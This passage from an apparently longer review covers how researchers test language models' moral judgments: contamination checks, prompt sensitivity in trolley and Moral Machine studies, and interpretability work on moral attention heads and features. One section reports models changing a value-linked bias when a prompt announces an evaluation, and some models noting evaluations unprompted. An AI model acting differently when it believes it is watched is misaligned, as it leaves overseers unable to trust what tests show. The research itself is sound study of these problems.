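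| | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, reworded | Correlation between own ratings of originals and reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

High correlations on the original scenarios are easy to get because nearly all of those acts are clearly good or clearly bad. A rater who gave every good act 4 and every bad act −4 would also correlate with people's averages at about 0.99. The reworded scenarios are a harder test, partly because people's ratings of them are closer to the middle of the scale and vary more. People didn't always follow the new meaning either, giving an average rating of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection.

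Still, a rating of −3.82 for giving an elder a shave can't be a response to his humiliation. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people about the original scenario must have come largely from other parts of the sentence, such as the words about cutting off an elder's beard. The man's purpose hardly affected the model's judgments, though it did affect people's, which is evidence against the shared-processing reading for this model and this case. The model might have read "shave" as a misprint, though the instructions said that odd words were not errors.

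GPT-4o-mini may have memorised the published scenario, but it may instead have learned from many other texts that cutting off an old man's beard is an insult, so this doesn't establish contamination. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could write new scenarios and alter them in the same way. A model that relies on memory of published items should miss the changed word only in those items, while one that relies on the overall wording should miss it in new scenarios too. Schröder and colleagues altered only published scenarios, so their results fit both explanations. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones may notice more of the changes.

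Centaur's result is perhaps the most surprising, because its developers had trained it to respond like people. Its ratings changed more than those of the two GPT models, but hardly more than those of the Llama model it came from. The difference between people and Centaur in the table's third column is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but separate regression lines for people and Centaur fitted the ratings significantly better than a single line, which suggests that the rewording affected the two differently.

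Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) reported in *Centaur* that the model predicted people's choices in several kinds of experiment outside its training data, including one on moral decisions. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that it has a basic problem understanding instructions, but Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* points out that they tested only four tasks and that Centaur still did best with the full context. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* found that smaller models trained on the same data lost 75.7% of what they had learned when the researchers hid the content of the stimuli and feedback, so those models did more than extend a participant's earlier choices. But they were much less consistent on experiments outside their training data, and Schröder and colleagues' scenarios would be outside Centaur's.

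### Detecting contamination

In a completion test, a researcher removes part of an item and asks the model to fill the gap. For example, the researcher could remove Denise's name from the runaway-train story. Nothing in the plot suggests "Denise", so a model that supplies it has probably seen the story.

The results of a completion test depend heavily on which words are removed. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, removed the longest content word from each of 513 questions in the knowledge benchmark MMLU, and six models restored the exact word 47.4% of the time on average. The paper compares this with a chance rate of almost zero, which assumes that a model that hadn't memorised the question would pick a word at random. But a model can often infer the missing word from the rest of the question, so much of the 47.4% may be ordinary prediction.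 Completion tests can also fail to detect that a vignette was in the training data if the model didn't memorise its wording, or that the model learned the finding from text that didn't include the vignette.

*LogProber* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) instead measures how easily a model predicts the whole question. It records the probability the model gives each token before reading it, then adds up the logarithms of those probabilities. For example, if the first five tokens of a memorised text have probabilities of 0.01, 0.2, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.99, the running total is −4.6, −6.2, −6.3, −6.3 and −6.3. It flattens once the model has enough text to recognise the rest. If each token of a new text has a probability of 0.1, the total keeps falling, from −2.3 to −4.6, −6.9, −9.2 and −11.5.

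Binz and colleagues used an early form of this method to check Centaur's data for text that the underlying Llama model had memorised. They fitted the curve

running total after *x* tokens = −A(1 − e^(−B*x*))

where A sets the depth at which the curve levels off and B sets how quickly it does so. They took a log B of 1 or more as a sign of possible memorisation, and found no such sign in any experiment. But they had transcribed the experiments into text themselves, so there was little reason to expect Llama to know that text by heart. The check can't show whether Llama had read the published papers.

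LogProber also misses contamination when a model is trained to predict the correct answers to questions but not the questions themselves. Yax and colleagues trained a model this way on a set of reasoning puzzles. Its accuracy rose, but LogProber detected no contamination. Developers often train models on instructions this way, so an assistant could have learned the expected verdict on a vignette during post-training without LogProber detecting it. Yax and colleagues did not test training on near-copies of the questions. The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

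Another method is to ask a model the same question repeatedly and treat nearly identical answers as a sign of memorisation. But a model may also answer consistently because it is confident. When Yax and colleagues tried the method on MMLU questions, it flagged the questions as memorised even for a control model they had not trained on them. So the fact that GPT-3.5 blamed the chairman nearly every time is weak evidence that it had memorised the story.

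Paraphrase tests reword questions without changing their meaning and check whether the answers change. They work on any model. Reddy M and Karmakar tried this with 100 MMLU questions, and average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. It fell to 54.5% when the questions also referred to key people and things indirectly. On questions about moral scenarios, this last change lowered accuracy by 19.8 points, though there were only about 17 questions per subject. A rewritten question may also be harder, or reflect the rewriter's habits. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and its accuracy on them was 8.9 points higher than on the originals.

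A model may also recognise an experiment that has been reworded. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) disguised well-known probability puzzles, and some of the stronger models still recognised the originals. This makes it hard to interpret answers that stay the same after rewording. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), which reworded a published scenario about insider trading, explains that consistent refusal could come from a robust disposition against insider trading or from training to recognise and refuse that scenario.

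Paraphrasing does even less to control for exposure to the published finding. A model trained on text about the Knobe effect can apply it to a mayor and a river as easily as to a chairman and the environment. Recent assistants still show the asymmetry when the scenario is paraphrased, which is good evidence that they don't depend on Knobe's exact words, but they may still have learned his result in training.

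### Searching the training data

The most direct approach is to search the model's training data, which is possible only when that data is open. *One Model, Many Morals* did this for OLMo-2-32B, looking for phrases that matched 26,382 of the model's English answers to moral questions, including the written reasoning. Only about 3.1% of the tokens in those answers belonged to a word-for-word match, and the share was similarly low in the five other languages. The matches were mostly in the middle of the reasoning rather than in the final decision. Correct and incorrect answers overlapped with the training data about equally, so copying more doesn't seem to have made the answers more accurate.

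These results make it unlikely that OLMo produces its moral reasoning mainly by combining passages copied from its training data. They are weaker evidence about whether it memorised its verdicts. "Permissible" is a single word, so a memorised verdict wouldn't look like a copied passage, and a model could restate a published finding from its training data in new words. The researchers also searched for the model's answers, not for the test cases. Searching the same data for each case, and for any verdict printed near it, would test for contamination much better.

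The absorbed-text reading also predicts low copying. A model that has learned how people usually assign blame should be able to write about a new case in its own words, and so should a model that judges the case in a human-like way. We therefore can't use low copying to tell which kind of model we have.

### What a clean test needs

The obvious first step is to write new cases. Hagendorff and colleagues recommend changing the agents and actions as well as the wording, and templates make it easier to generate many such cases. But later models may train on the paper that reports them. Yax and colleagues dealt with this by testing their new puzzles on a model whose training had finished before the puzzles appeared.

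Some cases should look familiar but call for a different answer. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the contestant does better by switching. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* altered the problem so that switching was wrong, and several models still recommended it. In a moral version, Knobe's chairman could order his staff to stop the programme instead of starting it, and the environment is harmed anyway. A model that still said he harmed the environment intentionally would probably be answering the original story. People would need to judge the altered story too, since some of them may also read it carelessly.

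Neither precaution rules out knowledge of a published effect. To do that, researchers need to test for effects that no paper has described, by running new experiments on people and testing the models before publishing the results. Suppose people blamed a driver more for an accident in a borrowed car than for the same accident in the driver's own. If a model showed the same difference, it couldn't have learned it from a report of the experiment, though it might have learned it from ordinary writing about borrowed things. If a model reproduced well-known effects but repeatedly missed new ones of similar size, that would be strong evidence that it had learned the well-known ones from the literature about them.

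## Is the model responding to the test rather than to the case?

A newly written vignette keeps a model from repeating a memorised one, but it can still look like a test. Psychologists have the same problem with people. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) describes asking some acquaintances for a favour and then telling them to do five push-ups. They typically asked "Why?", whereas another group, given the same instruction after agreeing to take part in a short experiment, typically asked "Where?"

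In another trial, volunteers were given about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and were told to keep working until the experimenter came back. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Other volunteers kept going for hours even when they had to tear up every sheet they finished. These informal trials had only three or four people per group, but they illustrate how much people will do to be what Orne calls a "good subject", someone who helps the experiment succeed.

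Orne uses the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that reveal an experiment's hypothesis to its participants. If they take the same test twice with a treatment in between, for example, they can tell that the experimenter expects a change. Orne thought that people mostly respond to such cues without realising it, and that the cues have the most effect when they convey the purpose without making it obvious. People who become fully aware of what the experimenter expects may try so hard to be honest that they err in the opposite direction, so demand characteristics can hide an effect as well as create one.

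### What demand could mean in a model

A model can also respond to the test rather than to the case. It might recognise Knobe's chairman story and give the answer the experiment is known for. It might agree with whatever view the questioner seems to hold, a habit called sycophancy, or condemn the chairman because that is the respectable thing to say. It might refuse to answer, or behave differently because the prompt looks like an evaluation. Models also have simpler habits unrelated to what anyone wants, such as preferring the option labelled "B", that make their answers depend on the test.

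The easiest way to test whether a model will produce an effect on cue is to name the effect in the prompt. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) did this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. In that experiment, several confederates give the same wrong answer to an easy question about the lengths of lines, and about a third of real participants go along with them. When the prompt described a routine group task, the open-weight OpenAI model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group in 120 trials. When the prompt called the task a replication of Asch's experiment, the model followed the group 83.3% of the time, sometimes after stating the correct answer. With strings of invented symbols instead of lines, it followed the group 39.2% of the time.

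Two Llama models almost never conformed in either condition, so this doesn't happen in every model. Bose also points out that the name of a conformity experiment may work as an instruction to conform. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about moral experiments whose prompts name the trolley problem.

### The "utilitarian turn"

In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode. They asked whether smarter models were undergoing a "utilitarian turn". Their prompt for the switch case began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" They then asked for a yes or no and the number of people who would die.

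In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Johannes Himmelreich repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and tried other versions of the prompt. He listed "No" before "Yes" in one, described the case instead of naming it in another, and asked in a third whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of 100 answers that endorsed pulling the lever.

| | Original | "No" listed first | Case described | "Is it morally permissible?" |
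|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |

The last two columns show almost no difference between GPT-4o and the reasoning models, so there was no sign of a utilitarian turn in the switch case. GPT-4o looks much less utilitarian than the reasoning models only in the first column.

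Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's 14% to refusals caused by the request for advice. On the original prompt, the model refused 21% of the time and gave no clear answer another 48%. But the version that described the case also asked "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o said yes every time, so a request for advice isn't enough to cause refusals. When the question was "Should you pull the lever?", GPT-4o stopped refusing but said no 59% of the time and yes 38%. Naming the problem without describing it therefore seems to affect the model's clear answers as well as its refusals. The two most successful prompts, as listed, also leave out the request for a number of deaths, which may have affected the answers.

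GPT-4o-mini's answers in the switch case are poor evidence that it favours saving the five. It endorsed pulling the lever almost every time, but in a version where "Yes" meant *not* pulling the lever, it still answered "Yes" 91% of the time, while o3-mini switched to "No" every time. GPT-4o-mini has no reasoning mode, so its answers would otherwise be an important counterexample to the utilitarian turn.

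The footbridge results are less clear. Each cell gives the percentages of responses that endorsed pushing the man, rejected it, or were refusals. GPT-4o's first cell adds up to 99 because one response was unclear.

| | Original | "No" listed first | Case described | "Is it morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 / 97 / 2 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 / 93 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 92 / 8 / 0 |
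| o3-mini (reasoning) | 2 / 12 / 86 | 2 / 46 / 52 | 71 / 29 / 0 | 53 / 47 / 0 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 5 / 40 / 55 | 6 / 66 / 28 | 43 / 27 / 30 | 9 / 88 / 3 |

GPT-4o rejected pushing the man whatever the wording. The reasoning models endorsed it more often, which partly confirms the original claim, but how much more often depended on the prompt. o3-mini often refused to answer the original prompt, which hid most of the answers it gave to other prompts. Listing "No" first cut its refusals by 34 percentage points, and all of those responses became "no". Describing the case eliminated the refusals, and most of its answers became "yes".

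Dropping refusals from the analysis would be a mistake. On the original switch prompt, GPT-4o gave 14 yeses, 17 noes and 69 answers that were neither. Counting only the clear answers gives 45% in favour of pulling the lever. If the model had answered clearly every time, the figure could have been anywhere from 14% to 83%.

Even an identical prompt can give different results on different days. On 5 March 2026, GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in 30% of 1,000 answers. On 14 March, the same version endorsed it in 14% of 100 answers. The gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, and the rate had been almost constant throughout the first session. Refusals and unclear answers rose from 49% to 69%, so OpenAI may have changed its safety filters or other software around the model. Himmelreich suggests a similar explanation but didn't record the identifier that would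 have shown such a change.

### When the labels decide

Kazuhiro Takemoto reported in 2024 that language models largely shared people's preferences in "Moral Machine" dilemmas, such as saving the larger group when a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced his results for Llama-2-7B. When they changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model's apparent preferences almost completely reversed.

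With the new labels, the model chose "(B)" nearly every time it gave a valid answer. This could look like a moral preference because Takemoto's program had not distributed the outcomes evenly between the two options. In dilemmas about group size, the first option, Case 1, saved the larger group about 75% of the time. A model that always picked the first option would therefore seem to prefer saving more people, and one that always picked the second would seem to prefer saving fewer, even if neither used the content of the dilemma.

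When Oh and Demberg balanced the options, some preferences disappeared, though larger models kept several. Oh and Demberg then compared 16 versions of the prompt on four open models. Llama-3.1-70B, the most consistent, made the same choice in all 16 versions for only 12.6% of the dilemmas. The other three did so for 1.3% or less.

They conclude from this that the models can't do moral reasoning in such dilemmas, which goes further than the data. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 would change some answers even if the prompt stayed the same. Requiring the same answer across 16 versions is also a strict standard. Given how often each change of wording altered Llama-3.1-70B's answers, only about 2% of dilemmas would have passed if those altered answers had been spread randomly across the dilemmas. In fact, 12.6% passed, which suggests that the model strongly favored one option in some dilemmas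 and was close to evenly split in others. It was most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans rather than pets. In a control where one option killed people and the other spared them, it chose correctly almost every time, so it could follow the instructions.

Models' verdicts on everyday dilemmas also depend partly on how the question is asked. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from Reddit. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts, about as many as would be expected from asking the same question twice. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. Changing the format of the question had the largest effect. When they moved the instructions or asked for an explanation before the verdict, the verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time.

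In a third version of the question, the model received no instructions and could reply freely. Its verdicts matched across all three versions in 35.7% of the cases. Some of the mismatches probably came from converting free replies into verdicts, since two human coders agreed on only 66.1% of a sample.

### When the prompt announces an evaluation

Some models reason in writing about whether a prompt is a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, examined whether it affects a bias connected to models' values. They asked models for accurate estimates of odd quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a bet would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so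 an unbiased model should land on the good side half the time. The measure of bias was

bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, which means that about 90% of their estimates landed on the good side.

The researchers then told some of the models, at the start of the prompt, that they were being tested on their behaviour. The bias shrank in almost all of them, and nearly vanished in Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest reasoning setting. In Gemini 3.1 Pro it reversed to favour the bad cause, much like the people Orne describes who overcorrect when they know what the experimenter expects.

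This is good evidence that announcing an evaluation can change answers that a model's values influence, but weaker evidence about moral vignettes. The user had asked for accuracy, so a model that suspected a test had an obvious reason to ignore the bet. The chairman story has no obviously right answer, so a model that suspected a test might condemn him more, refuse, or answer as before. Vignettes also already look like tests, so the announcement might add little. Putting the same note before both chairman stories would show whether it changes the gap between harm and help.

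Most models in the study rarely mentioned an evaluation unless the prompt did, but Kimi and Qwen models often mentioned one unprompted. The researchers mostly saw only summaries of the commercial models' reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned an evaluation in 5.1% of its full reasoning texts but in only 2.6% of the summaries.

### No settled judgment, or a hidden one?

A model's answers may be unstable because it has no settled judgment and constructs an answer from whatever the prompt contains. Himmelreich calls this the eliminativist reading, and o3's answers about the footbridge fit it fairly well. o3 endorsed pushing the man 43% of the time on one prompt and 9% on another, and refusals can't explain the difference, because most answers to both prompts were clear. If no wording is better evidence than another of what the model "really" thinks, averaging over wordings usefully summarises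 its behaviour but doesn't uncover a hidden opinion.

The other explanation is that the model has a settled judgment, which refusals and other habits sometimes hide. GPT-4o's answers in the switch case fit this explanation better. Two quite different prompts both brought its endorsement to nearly 100%. Describing the footbridge case didn't change its rejection of pushing, so describing a case doesn't simply make the model say yes.

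The two explanations may differ only in degree. Suppose the case and the wording each add something to the log-odds of "yes":

log(P(yes) / P(no)) = case + wording

Suppose one wording adds 1 to the log-odds of a "yes" and another subtracts 1. In a clear case, where the facts contribute 4, the probability of "yes" is 99% with the first wording and 95% with the second. In a balanced case, where they contribute 0, it is 73% and 27%. The change in wording barely affects the clear case but reverses the majority answer in the balanced one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results fit this pattern, since models changed their verdicts mostly in dilemmas where they had already been inconsistent when asked the same question several times.

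A researcher could also use the formula to test whether the model has a settled judgment, by estimating the effect of each wording on one set of cases and using it to predict the answers to others. If the predictions worked, we could reasonably say that the model had a stable tendency about each case and a separate habit of responding to the wording. If the effect of a wording varied unpredictably from case to case, there would be little reason to speak of one judgment behind the answers.

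Some instability is also normal in people. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that models' choices became less pro-social when irrelevant negative material was placed before a case, and more pro-social when the material was positive. It notes similar trends in human moral psychology. Some rewordings also change the question. Someone can think that pushing the man is permissible and still not advise it, so GPT-4o-mini's 92% and 0% could be consistent.

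### Designs that separate the test from the case

A disguised case keeps the moral structure of a famous experiment but removes the cues that identify it. In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether diverting the trolley was permissible, whether they would divert it, and what they would do in an equivalent story about an air crash. Only Llama-3.1-70B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 approved or chose the action every time in all three. GPT-4o did so in 97%, 100% and 75% of its answers, and Aya-23 in 3%, 30% and 100%. A drop in the air-crash version could mean that the familiar story had prompted a stock answer, but the plane may also raise new considerations, so people should judge both stories too, for comparison.

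Another approach is to state a false hypothesis in the prompt, saying that researchers expect people to call the chairman's help intentional but not his harm, which is the reverse of Knobe's finding. Other runs would state the true finding or no expectation. Suppose that with no hint, the model calls the harm intentional 50 percentage points more often than the help. If this gap is 53 points with the true hypothesis and 47 with the false one, the model hardly responds to such hints. If it is 80 and −20, the model follows them readily. Bose proposes a similar test, giving a task the name of the wrong experiment, but has not run it.

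Even a large shift would show only that the model responds to a stated hypothesis, not that it had guessed one in the original test. An obvious hint might also make the model overcorrect. Orne recommends asking participants afterwards what they thought the experiment was about, and in one of his studies an effect appeared only in those who could state the hypothesis. A researcher can ask a model this in a separate session, so that the question can't influence the verdict. If the side-effect asymmetry were equally strong in stories whose purpose the model couldn't identify, guessing the hypothesis would be an unlikely cause.

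The form of the question needs the same care. Himmelreich's prompts often changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change mattered. A fuller design would test every combination of three choices: whether the prompt names the case or describes it, whether it asks for advice or asks if the action is permissible, and whether "yes" or "no" comes first. It should include questions where "yes" means rejecting the action, since some models favour "no" whatever the question. It should also count refusals separately.

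Researchers should also repeat the whole set on several dates and mix the prompts within each session. Otherwise, a change in the company's software could look like an effect of wording. With a downloadable model, they can rule out such changes by keeping the weights and the surrounding software fixed.

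## Do models have dedicated machinery for moral judgment?

Mocking a crying child is immoral, ignoring the host at a party is rude, and going camping without checking the tent is careless. We disapprove of all three, but psychologists disagree about whether we judge the mockery differently from the other two.

The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel argued that morality is a domain of its own. On this view, people see moral violations as more serious than breaches of convention, and as wrong everywhere, even if an authority permits them. A child might say, for example, that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine with the teacher's permission. Haidt, and separately Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, treat moral judgment as one use of a broader capacity to evaluate conduct.

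A language model might likewise have components that it uses only for moral judgments, or it might use the same ones to judge mockery, rudeness and carelessness. If the components are shared, a human-like moral effect could come from a general tendency to evaluate things as good or bad.

A model's answers alone can't show whether it has dedicated machinery for moral judgment. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) tested Delphi, an early model built to give moral verdicts, on 16 odd but harmless acts, such as putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad. People gave such acts an average of 0.2 on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4, but Delphi called 11 of them "wrong". Perhaps it couldn't tell morality from taste, or perhaps it could but used "wrong" for both.

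### Separating morality from other norms

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Davide Liga, Liuwen Yu and Matteo Magnini looked for the difference inside 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters. Seven are base models, and the other seven are their post-trained versions.

A prompt like "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has a moral subject, asks for a judgment of conduct, and contains the word "morally". A component that affects the answer could be responding to any of these. Liga and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of short phrases, one morally better than the other, that differ by only one to three tokens.

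| Kind of pair | Example |
|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting or mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | Greeting or avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetics | Trimming or hacking a mansion's hedges |
| Evidence | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| Descriptive | The harvest after steady rain or severe drought |

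Five annotators, who did not know the intended categories, rated 242 pairs. The researchers kept the 227 pairs for which at least four annotators agreed with the intended answers about which version was better and what kind of standard applied. Of these, 80 were moral, 107 involved another norm and 40 were descriptive. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the pairs involving other norms 0.2, so the comparison cases did look non-moral to people.

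The researchers gave each model every phrase twice, followed once by "is morally" and once by "is". Two opening sentences, which called a sunny day good and a flat tyre bad, made the model more likely to continue with an evaluation. The researchers added up the probabilities of 14 approving words, such as "justified", and subtracted those of 14 disapproving ones, such as "wrong". The difference in this score between two versions of a phrase measures how much more favourably the model rates the better version.

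### The heads behind the verdicts

The main analysis uses activation patching on attention heads, which carry information between tokens. Liga and colleagues copied one head's output from the better version of a pair into the worse version, and recorded the change in the score as that head's effect. They then calculated each head's share of the effects:

share = size of this head's effect ÷ sum of the sizes of all heads' effects

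The researchers had already used a separate set of pairs to pick the ten attention heads in each model that seemed to matter most for moral answers. If those heads were specific to moral judgment, their combined share should be larger for the new moral pairs than for the pairs about other norms. Averaged over the 14 models, the moral share divided by the other-norm share was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). These heads were therefore about as important for judgments of manners, prudence, aesthetics and evidence as for moral judgments.

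In the smallest Llama model, the average attention head's effect was only 1.03 times as large on moral prompts as on prompts about other norms when both used the same ending and answer words. The original control prompts would have suggested that most heads were specialized for morality, since 442 of the 512 had a significantly larger effect on the moral prompts, and the average effect was 2.25 times as large. But those controls also had different endings, such as "is typically", and different answer words, and they did not concern anyone's conduct.

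Heads chosen using moral pairs can also look slightly specialised for morality by chance. To check, the researchers chose ten heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half, then did the same with the other norms. With "morally" in the prompt, the heads chosen on moral pairs favoured moral pairs by a ratio of 1.04, and those chosen on other norms favoured other norms by 1.01, so neither set was clearly specialised.

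The models also rely on the original ten heads. With "morally" in the prompt, replacing the heads' output with its average reduced the preference for the better version by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on other norms. The heads also matter for sentences the researchers didn't write. The researchers repeated the test on 400 sentences from ETHICS, an existing benchmark. Half describe acceptable behaviour, such as teaching an enormous dog to shake hands, and half describe unacceptable behaviour, such as smothering a crying baby. Replacing the ten heads' output reduced the difference in scores between the two groups by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

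The evidence is weaker that the heads help a model decide what is better. When the model had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B", removing the ten heads had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets in only 6 of the 14 models for moral pairs and 7 of the 14 for other norms. In the remaining models, the heads may mainly help turn a preference into an approving or disapproving word.

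The ten heads aren't limited to judging conduct either. The researchers added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. When the word "morally" was left out, the heads had the same share for these pairs as for the pairs about norms. Language models rather than people checked the extra pairs, but the result suggests machinery more general than a capacity to evaluate conduct. Steering also supports this, because adding a single direction, derived from the other-norm pairs, made all 14 models evaluate moral, other-norm and descriptive phrases more favourably.

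### What the models keep separate

The models can distinguish the norms even though they use the same heads for them. Liga and colleagues gave each model five examples, then had it complete a prompt made up of a phrase followed by "is a matter of". The standard to which the models gave the highest probability matched the annotators' for 81 to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% for guessing.

This information has a small effect on moral verdicts. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers removed or exchanged the direction in the hidden state that they associated with moral words. In seven of them, this reduced the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2 to 11% and had a smaller effect or none on the other pairs. The researchers derived the direction from words for the categories rather than from the pairs, so it wasn't fitted to the test cases.

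Other apparently moral components did less well on a stricter test. In four Llama models, the researchers found neurons whose removal reduced moral preferences by 5 to 9% and left other preferences almost unchanged. To check whether these neurons were responding to subjects common in moral cases, such as danger, the researchers wrote 23 sets of "twins" that differ only in who bears the consequences, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. Removing the neurons weakened judgments of both versions about equally, apart from a difference of one or two percentage points in the two largest Llama models. The neurons therefore seem to respond mostly to danger, regardless of who faces it.

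The models themselves did distinguish the twins. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, their preference for the better version was clearly stronger when other people bore the consequences. It was not clearly weaker in any combination.

A classifier could identify the norm from the output of the ten selected heads 83% of the time, but it did just as well with ten random heads, so the selected heads are not special in carrying this information.

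### Features that respond to the word "morally"

Many studies look for moral concepts using sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to approximate a model's hidden state as a weighted sum of a few "features" drawn from a large set. Researchers then label a feature, for example as "morality", based on the texts that activate it.

Liga and colleagues examined 14 such sets of features from seven of their models, and in each set selected the features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. When a descriptive phrase ended in "is morally", these features were 70 to 99% as active as they were for moral phrases. When a moral phrase ended in just "is", they were only 1 to 33% as active. So a feature that seems to represent morality may be active when a phrase about a harvest ends in "is morally", but nearly inactive when a phrase about mocking a child ends in "is".

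The word "ethically" produced about four-fifths as much feature activity as "morally", "socially" about half as much, and "logically" about a third. Starting the sentence with "Morally speaking" had hardly any effect, so the features depend mainly on the word at the position where the researchers measured them.

The models may still have features for moral content, because the sparse autoencoders captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair and could easily have missed some. A few of the features that separated moral pairs from pairs about other norms affected moral verdicts. When the researchers selected such features using half the pairs and removed them when testing the other half, moral preferences fell by 5 to 10% in some of the small models.

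### Other evidence for moral representations

The study by Liga and colleagues suggests several controls to apply before calling a component moral:

- compare moral cases with other norms, using the same sentence structure and answer words;
- take out words such as "morally" and see whether the component still responds;
- select the component on some cases and test it on others;
- change the component's activity and check that moral verdicts change more than other verdicts do, and more than they would with a random component.

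Other studies have used only some of these. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* is based on Haidt and others' Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, the researchers averaged a model's hidden states over about 200 short scenarios that violate it, then subtracted the average over breaches of social convention. Such breaches are a better comparison than neutral text because they are also violations.

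The researchers then steered 14 models along these directions and measured their answers to a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concern, they found a layer where stronger steering raised the score for that concern almost linearly. They searched every layer and picked one where the score moved in the expected direction, which makes the high count weaker evidence. Small changes to a hidden state often have roughly linear effects, and a random direction might raise the score at about half the layers. The study reports no test with random directions. Steering lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points, so it probably did not seriously damage the models.

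A further experiment provides better evidence. The researchers used a direction running from authority to care, used the moral questionnaire to choose the layer, and then measured answers to a separate questionnaire about values. Six measures from the values questionnaire each moved as human research would predict in 10 or 11 of the 14 models. Answers to a question about political views did so in only four. None of these experiments measured judgments of manners or prudence, so they can't show that the directions affect moral judgments in particular.

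In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for six moral concerns (the same five plus liberty) on a small OLMo model and found that the probes' directions partly overlap. Their average cosine similarity was 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For six non-moral properties, such as tense and sentiment, the average was 0.013.

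The moral directions therefore share something, but it may not be morality. Moral sentences also tend to be emotionally charged, and the study didn't compare them with emotional but non-moral sentences. It also didn't compare morality with other norms, so the overlap could reflect a general representation of good or bad conduct. The similarity also depends heavily on the comparison text. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six kinds of non-moral content with one shared set of neutral sentences, instead of giving each its own matched set, their average similarity was 0.53, twice that of the moral concerns.

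Both studies suggest that models distinguish moral concerns without arranging them as the theory predicts. The theory groups care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, but sanctity stood apart in 12, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of the predicted grouping, although with only six directions, the test could not have reached the usual level of significance.

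*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026), an exploratory audit, provides the weakest evidence about moral machinery. The researchers ran 54 moral prompts through a platform that lists a model's most active neurons with automatically written descriptions. About 5% of the descriptions contained ethical terms. Without matched non-moral prompts for comparison, it is unclear whether 5% is high. The list of ethical terms included "values", "safety" and "consequence", which could appear in descriptions of neurons that respond to factory rules or computer bugs.

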